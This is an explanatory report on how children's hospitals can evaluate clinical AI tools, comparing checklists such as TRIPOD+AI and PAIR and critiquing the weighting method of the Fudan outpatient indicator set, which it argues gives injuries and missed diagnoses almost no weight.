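Suppose a supplier offers the example hospital a deterioration alert that has seven faults, along with a research paper and a launch plan. One evaluator checks the paper against TRIPOD+AI, and another works through PAIR.

| Fault | Would TRIPOD+AI reveal it? | Would PAIR reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developers chose the threshold on the test set | Yes, it asks how they chose the threshold | Probably not, it has no question about this |
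| Predicted risks are much too high because the developers gave rare events extra weight | Yes, it asks about the weighting and any correction | Yes, it asks for calibration |
| Sensitivity is only 65% in infants | Perhaps, it asks for key subgroups but does not list children's age bands | Perhaps, it asks for results by age |
| Blood pressures reach the live record 40 minutes late | No, it asks when staff took the measurement | Only if the hospital runs a prospective test |
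| The bedside screen gives a 15-year-old's pregnancy test as a reason for the alert | No | Yes, it asks about adolescent confidentiality |
| Nobody has decided when to retire the alert | No | Yes, it asks for retirement criteria |
| There are 12 false alarms for each true one, and staff will accept nine | It asks for measures of usefulness but sets no limit | It asks about alert fatigue but sets no limit |

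TRIPOD+AI is better for finding faults in the analysis than in the plan for using the tool, for which PAIR is the better choice. This difference is intentional, so a hospital that uses only one of them should know which of these areas it still has to check.

Infants are the most worrying case because, with only 20 events, chance could hide the low sensitivity. A supplier could provide results for every age band, and the evaluator could mark PAIR's item complete, without anyone discovering the problem. The hospital should therefore mark the item "unknown" when an age band has too few events.

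An evaluation that follows PAIR could also miss the late blood pressures, because PAIR calls for prospective testing only where feasible. A hospital short of time might decide that a silent trial is not feasible. The SickKids kidney model did well on past data but failed when it first ran live, so a tight schedule is not a good enough reason to skip the silent trial.

### Testing the frameworks themselves

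A hospital can evaluate the checklist itself by asking how its items were chosen, whether different people reach the same verdict with it, and whether tools that do well on it turn out to be safer.

#### How the authors chose the items

The large general guidelines used a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposed items over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers. For TRIPOD+AI, 170 people rated 65 items in the first round and 200 rated 59 in the second, before 28 people attended a final meeting. An item needed 70% support. The item on involving patients and the public got 69%, but the steering group kept it for the meeting, where attendees approved it. Only three people in the second round said they worked in patient representation or engagement, so a different panel might have produced a different result. Respondents' listed fields include radiology and pathology but not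 paediatrics, although some of those who chose "clinical" may have been paediatricians.

*Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence* (Vasey, 2023) describes a similar process for DECIDE-AI, with 151 experts from 18 countries and a pilot of the draft checklist. The FUTURE-AI consortium has 117 members from 50 countries and went through seven rounds of feedback.

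The paediatric frameworks have a narrower base. ACCEPT-AI has four authors, who acknowledge that it has not yet been through a Delphi process. *Applied artificial intelligence for global child health* also notes that it needs wider agreement. Chng and colleagues developed PEARL-AI from a search of PubMed, the first 40 results of a Google search and the websites of relevant organisations. They rate the evidence for all its recommendations as Level C (expert opinion) because, they say, there are no randomised trials of AI in children's health care. The Vanderbilt trial was in fact one, but it did not test any of PEARL-AI's recommendations, so the low rating is still right.

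Sezgin and Boch built PAIR from a literature review and organised it using two established models of how new practices spread in health care. They set no numerical pass marks because they wanted to avoid "arbitrary technical constraints", and they suggest that PAIR could become a scoring system once there is evidence to support the numbers. Their reason is sound, because the acceptable number of false alarms depends on what staff do in response. RISED shows how a general limit can give the wrong answer for a rare outcome. But without pass marks, a hospital eager to launch can decide that almost any result is good enough. It can prevent this by setting its own pass marks for PAIR's domains before it sees the data.

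A large panel can make sure that a list includes everything its members consider important, but it can't show that following the list improves care. Its members may also all overlook the same thing. Evans and colleagues found that none of the 32 frameworks they examined suggested involving clinicians in preparing the data or in monitoring after launch. This is a serious omission because nurses and doctors are often the first to notice a run of false alarms.

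#### Whether users agree

The papers that introduced ACCEPT-AI, PEARL-AI and PAIR do not report any test of whether two users reach the same verdict. Disagreement seems likely, because PEARL-AI users must judge whether a tool carries "no or minimal potential risk of harm", and PAIR users must judge whether its performance is adequate for the intended use. A cautious intensive care doctor and an enthusiastic data scientist could read the same file and answer differently. PAIR's maturity levels are also adaptable, so two hospitals might define them differently and then compare their results as if the definitions were the same. Even with DATA-CARE, which has fairly detailed criteria, total scores were identical in less than two-thirds of cases.

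A children's hospital could test with little effort how consistently its reviewers apply PAIR. Two small groups could independently apply it to the same five tools and then compare their answers item by item. Five tools are too few to measure agreement reliably, but the comparison would show which questions the hospital needs to define more clearly.

#### Whether a good result predicts a safer launch

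No published study appears to have tested whether hospitals that use any of these frameworks have safer launches. The closest evidence comes from another checklist, which isn't specific to children. Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues (*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, 2026) developed it at an English district hospital from problems staff had met while introducing AI, mainly software for detecting fractures and for prostate scans. They then scored how ready each project had been at the start, giving one point for each item in place and half a point for each partly in place.

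| Domain | Fracture tool | Prostate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Information governance and ethics | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Local validation and performance | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Workforce readiness | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Monitoring and stop rules | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All eight domains | 35 of 46 | 29 of 46 |

The scores show a plausible pattern of complete paperwork but incomplete plans for training staff and stopping a faulty tool. They can't show that the checklist predicts problems, because the team wrote its questions after seeing these projects' problems. The raters also knew how the projects had gone, and nobody measured agreement between raters. Adesuyi and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and advise against using the scores to decide whether a tool should go live.

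To test a checklist fairly, researchers would score tools before launch, hide the scores from the people who record problems, and compare the scores with the recorded problems a year later. If 40% of low-scoring tools and 20% of high-scoring tools had a serious problem in their first year, researchers would need about 80 launches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single children's hospital introduces 160 tools, so a network of hospitals would have to agree on one checklist and on what counts as a serious problem.

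### Separate frameworks for children, or extra items in general ones?

The main argument for separate paediatric frameworks is that general ones omit questions that matter in children's care. *Applied artificial intelligence for global child health* makes this criticism of SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. An evaluator could answer every item in TRIPOD+AI without considering who consents for a child in state care, whether a parent can see a teenager's results, or whether a tool fails in newborns despite good overall results for under-18s. When companies can choose what to disclose, they often omit information about children, as the public documents for US devices show.

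One argument against separate paediatric frameworks is that many developers whose tools are used on children may never read them. Many of these tools were designed for adults, and a company that makes software for adult X-rays has little reason to open a checklist called PEARL-AI. It is more likely to consult TRIPOD+AI when it writes up its study, so an item there about children's ages could affect far more tools. Separate frameworks also repeat a lot of material. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that parts of ACCEPT-AI overlap with SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, and they designed its recommendations so that they could also fit into general guidelines. A hospital that filled in all three paediatric frameworks would answer several questions about fairness and data protection more than once, leaving less time for a silent trial.

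For reporting, adding items to the general guidelines is better than creating a separate paediatric checklist. A few items would cover most of what the guidelines lack for children: the number of children and events in each age band, accuracy in each band, whether the training data came from adults, and how the model handles measurements whose normal range changes with age. A paediatric checklist makes more sense for deciding whether to deploy a model, because adolescent privacy and communication with families depend on how a particular hospital works.

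Without waiting for new guidelines, hospitals can send the supplier TRIPOD+AI with those extra questions, judge the supporting studies with PROBAST+AI, and use PAIR to plan the launch. Each PAIR item needs a named person, a piece of evidence and, where possible, a pass mark. If the answer to an item is "not feasible", the oversight group should record the reason and decide whether the tool can safely go live without it.

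## Scoring a tool in use with the Fudan indicator set

Working through PAIR gives a hospital a list of answers, which managers can't easily compare from one quarter to the next. The Children's Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai has tried to turn evaluation into a continuing score. *Constructing and implementing a performance evaluation indicator set* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of weighted indicators, built into the hospital's information system, for decision support in outpatient clinics. This kind of score is the sum of each indicator multiplied by its weight, so the weights determine what it measures. In the Fudan set, the cost of training staff has more than 50 times the weight of injuries linked to the tool.

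### What the set contains

The set has three top-level indicators, 15 second-level ones and 47 third-level ones.

| Top level | Second level | Examples from the third level |
|---|---|---|
| User experience | Usefulness, convenience, accessibility, privacy, satisfaction | Accuracy of the tool's information, response speed |
| Organisational performance | Cost, efficiency, workability, risk, future prospects | Training cost, false-negative diagnoses |
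| Societal performance | Innovation, effect, feasibility, security, sustainability | Waiting time, injuries linked to the tool |

Users, managers and the public supply the data for 17 of the 47 third-level indicators by answering questionnaires on a five-point scale. Data for the other 30 come from hospital systems.

The list is broad, but none of its indicators measures false alarms. None covers results by age either, although Wang and colleagues mention the wide range of ages as one reason why evaluation is more complex in paediatrics. Some indicators, such as national policy support, don't measure the tool at all, so a change in government policy could alter the score of unchanged software. For others, it isn't obvious whether a higher or lower value is better. A shorter consultation may mean that the doctor is efficient or rushed, and close agreement between doctors and the tool may mean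 that doctors are following its mistakes.

### How the experts chose the indicators

The team reviewed English and Chinese literature from 1990 to 2022, then held an online focus group with four physicians, two nurses, two radiologists, a pharmacist and two professors of AI. Two researchers combined the results into 56 third-level indicators.

In March 2023, the team then ran a Delphi survey, the method also used for TRIPOD+AI. In the first round, 52 experts rated the importance of each indicator from 1 to 5 and could suggest changes; 49 of them completed the second round. After the first round, the team dropped five indicators, including the number of jobs displaced by the tool. It also replaced five others, such as counts of patents and software copyrights, with one about how far the tool had led the hospital to redesign its services. After the second round, the team changed only the wording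 of three indicators.

The first panel had 38 clinicians and pharmacists and 14 AI engineers and researchers, all from the paediatric committee of one national association. It included no parents or patient representatives. These experts know the tools well, but parents might care less than they do about innovation and more about missed diagnoses.

The published rule for removing indicators contains a misprint. As written, it removes those with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.25 or less, which are the ones experts agreed on most. *Development of a nutritional management protocol* uses the usual rule, which keeps them. All 47 final indicators are below 0.25, so the team presumably applied the usual rule too. Unclear reporting is common in consensus studies. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a guideline unrelated to the Atlanta project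 of the same name, sets out what researchers should report.

#### What Kendall's coefficient shows

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures how similarly experts rank a set of items. An analyst converts each expert's ratings to ranks and adds up the ranks for each item. The more the experts agree, the more these totals differ from one another. W is the spread of the totals divided by the largest possible spread, so it runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

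W was 0.135 in the first round and 0.312 in the second. For panels of this size, those values correspond to average correlations between two experts' rankings of about 0.12 and 0.30. Both results were statistically significant, but this shows only that the experts agreed more than they would have by chance.

Researchers describe similar values very differently. Wang and colleagues call anything below 0.2 poor, including the value from their own first round. On the scale in *Development of a nutritional management protocol*, 0.312 is just inside the "moderate" band. *Development of health emergency response capability evaluation framework for primary health institutions* calls values of 0.16 to 0.20 satisfactory.

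W can be low even when experts agree that every item on a list is important. In *An expert-informed framework of school conditions potentially supporting adolescent physical activity habits*, all 16 experts rated every retained item 4 or 5 for importance, yet W was only 0.115 across the candidate items. The Fudan panel's average ratings for the final 47 indicators were also high, from 4.1 to 4.9. The panel therefore agreed that everything on the list was important, but agreed much less on what was most important. This is reasonable support for the list but weak support for any weights based on the panel's ratings.

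### Weights from the experts' ratings

The team calculated one set of weights with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which compares two indicators at a time. A score of 1 means the two are equally important, and 9 means one is far more important than the other. If A is twice as important as B and four times as important as C, and B is twice as important as C, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Real comparisons are rarely this consistent, so software finds the weights that fit them best.

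The software does this at each level and multiplies the results. In the Fudan set, societal performance has a weight of 0.539. Security gets about 10% of that, and injuries linked to the tool get about 13% of the security weight, so their final AHP weight is 0.007.

Some teams ask experts to make these comparisons in a separate round, as in *Social support ecosystems for adolescent physical activity*. Wang and colleagues instead derived them from the importance ratings in the second round. In nearly every group of indicators, those with higher ratings have lower weights, which appears to be a mistake. For example, injuries have the highest rating in their group (4.78 out of 5) but the lowest weight, and the same is true of user experience among the three top-level indicators. The most likely explanation is that the team entered the comparisons the wrong way round, although only the comparison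 tables could confirm this. Reversing them would roughly triple the AHP weight of injuries, to about 0.02.

### Weights from variation in the data

The second set of weights comes from the entropy method, which ignores opinions and gives more weight to indicators that vary more. The assumption, as *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* explains, is that these contain more information relevant to the decision. *Coupling Coordination Analysis of Medical Service Capacity* gives the standard formula. For an indicator with values x₁, x₂ and x₃ in three quarters, the steps are:

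1. Calculate each quarter's share of the total: pᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)
2. Calculate the entropy: e = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3
3. Calculate 1 − e, and divide it by the sum of 1 − e for all indicators to get the weight.

Suppose a tool contributes to six injuries in nine months. The weight depends on when they happen:

| Injuries in each quarter | Shares | Entropy (e) | 1 − e |
|---|---|---|---|
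| 2, 2, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows *A Strong Sustainability Paradigm Based Analytical Hierarchy Process (SSP-AHP) Method* (2023) in setting p ln p to 0 when p is 0. An indicator concentrated in a single quarter gets the most weight, and one that is equal in all three quarters gets none. Injuries would therefore get no weight if a tool injured 20 children every quarter. If it injured nobody, the shares would be 0/0 and the weight would be undefined.

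#### The published method and the published weights

The formula printed in the Fudan paper instead adds up the terms for all indicators as well as all quarters, which would give every indicator the same entropy and the same weight, 1/47 or about 0.021. But the weights in the paper's table are far from equal.

Before calculating entropy, the team also rescaled each indicator so that its worst quarter became 0 and its best became 1. For an indicator where a higher value is better, the formula is:

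(x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

This is 0/0 for an indicator that never changes, and it greatly exaggerates small changes. Satisfaction scores of 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 would become 0, 0 and 1, which gives the largest possible weight. With data from three quarters, 1 − e would be between 0.37 and 1 for every indicator that changed at all, so none of them could have three times the weight of another. The published entropy weights run from below 0.001 to 0.277, so they can't have come from the printed steps. They look more like what the standard formula gives for the original values.

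According to the paper, the two sets of weights are combined by multiplying each indicator's AHP weight by its entropy weight, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. An indicator with an entropy weight of zero would then have a combined weight of zero, however important the experts thought it was. The weights in the table don't fit this formula either. They closely match a weighted average of 37% AHP weight and 63% entropy weight. The team's Python code is in a supplement, and a hospital that wants to copy the method should check what the code does.

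### What the weights reward

| Indicator | Experts' average rating | AHP weight | Entropy weight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 4.27 | 0.052 | 0.277 | 0.193 |
| Consultation time | 4.51 | 0.017 | 0.159 | 0.106 |
| Cost of an outpatient visit | 4.49 | 0.020 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Waiting time | 4.65 | 0.007 | 0.141 | 0.091 |
| False-negative diagnoses | 4.69 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
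| Injuries linked to the tool | 4.78 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Accuracy of the tool's information | 4.76 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Six measures of cost and time (the first four in the table, plus implementation cost and doctors' decision time) make up about two-thirds of the combined weight. If a hospital scored every indicator from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the scores for false negatives and injuries both fell from 1 to 0, the total would fall by only 0.006. Raising the training cost score from 0.50 to 0.54 would more than offset that. Correcting the apparent reversal in the AHP weights would not solve this, because the combined weight of injuries would still be below 0.01.

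The paper labels its top-level indicators inconsistently, so a reader could also assign their weights to the wrong ones. In the abstract and discussion, I-1 is organisational performance, I-2 is societal performance and I-3 is user experience, but in the tables, I-1 is user experience, I-2 is organisational performance and I-3 is societal performance. The tables are probably right, since satisfaction with the tool comes under I-1 and costs come under I-2. If so, the combined weights are 0.067 for user experience, 0.543 for organisational performance and 0.391 for societal performance.

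Other composite scores in health care have had similar problems. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) describes a US patient safety index that originally gave more weight to common incidents than to rarer ones, regardless of harm. Pressure ulcers had 18 times the weight of postoperative hip fractures. The developers have since revised the index.

The choice of method can also change the result. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement* (McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of US hospital star ratings in which reasonable alternative methods changed the ratings of half the hospitals, on average. Of the 325 publications it reviewed that developed composite measures, only 64 reported a reasonably thorough analysis of this uncertainty. The Fudan paper doesn't report how its weights would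 change under other methods.

### Would more data help?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many indicators have an entropy weight of 0.000. They explain that the method gives very little weight to data that change only slightly, and they call for longer observation or more frequent collection. Their data cover three quarters of 2023, although they mention four collections in the limitations section.

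Variation is the wrong basis for these weights, even if more data would give a better estimate of it. If a tool missed 20% of serious diagnoses every quarter for three years, false negatives would have an entropy weight of zero. A single injury in those three years would give injuries the largest possible value of 1 − e. If injuries then began to happen every quarter, their weight would fall. Collecting data monthly might raise the weight of rare events, but mainly because small counts vary by chance.

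The entropy method makes more sense for comparing several options than for monitoring one tool. *Comprehensive evaluation of preventive medicine talent in Chinese medical vocational colleges* uses it to compare 20 colleges. If all 20 have the same result on one indicator, that indicator can't help anyone choose between them, so ignoring it does no harm. A hospital that monitors one tool needs to know whether the tool is good enough, and the rate of missed diagnoses is highly relevant to that even when it is steady. *Resilience assessment and improvement for electric power transmission systems against typhoon disasters* (2022), which describes the same method, acknowledges that the method ignores how important the indicators are.

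Checking the weights against a similar method wouldn't reveal the problem. *Coupling Coordination Analysis of Medical Service Capacity* compared its entropy weights with weights based on the coefficient of variation and found a correlation of 0.992. Both methods give more weight to indicators that vary more, so their weights can agree closely and still be unsuitable.

No hospital appears to have published a later use of the Fudan set, and the Fudan team doesn't appear to have published revised weights. Elsewhere in China, Chen, Cui and colleagues reviewed indicators for nursing tools to help researchers build a standard set (*Scoping review of evaluation indicators for nursing clinical decision support systems*).

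### Keeping safety outside the score

The simplest fix is to take safety out of the weighted total and set minimum conditions that the tool must meet regardless of its other results. Profit, Typpo and colleagues (2010) support this approach for scoring children's care in *Improving benchmarking by using an explicit framework*. They note that when a score simply adds up its parts, good results can make up for bad ones. They recommend considering methods that don't allow this, because poor care in any area can affect a child for years. They would also keep deaths in a score for acute care, even though deaths are too rare to distinguish good hospitals from bad ones. Otherwise, a hospital could get credit for stays that were short because patients died. For the same reason, the score for a tool that shortens consultations could include injuries and missed diagnoses.

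For an outpatient tool, the conditions could be:

| Condition | How the hospital checks it | If the tool doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| No serious injury to which the tool contributed | A clinician outside the project reviews every reported injury | Pause the tool until the investigation ends |
| No more than 10% of serious diagnoses missed | Staff follow up all flagged children and a random sample of the others | Review every missed case, and pause if the tool is at fault |
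| No more false alarms than clinicians agreed to accept | Staff count flagged children without the diagnosis | Review the threshold |

These limits are illustrative. As with PAIR's items, the hospital should mark a condition "unknown" when there are too few cases to judge it. For example, if the tool missed two of 40 serious diagnoses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 17%. Staff need to follow up some unflagged children because a missed diagnosis appears in the record only if somebody later makes the right one. The hospital should also check the second condition in each age band.

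The hospital would report a weighted score only for a tool that had met every condition. The score could cover costs, waiting times and satisfaction. Clinicians, managers and parents would agree on the weights before seeing the data and keep them fixed for at least a year, because recalculating them every quarter could change the score even when the tool's performance had not changed. Control charts are a better way to use variation, because they can signal a change without altering an indicator's weight. The hospital should also try other reasonable weights, and if these change the verdict, it should rely on the separate results. McDonnell and colleagues suggest using dashboards to show the measures both individually and together.

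Minimum conditions can also create bad incentives. Profit and colleagues cite the criticism that scores requiring success on every measure can encourage treatment with little benefit. If the only condition were a strict limit on missed diagnoses, a hospital could meet it by lowering the tool's threshold until the tool flagged nearly every child. A limit on false alarms would prevent this, so the hospital would have to add that measure to the Fudan set.
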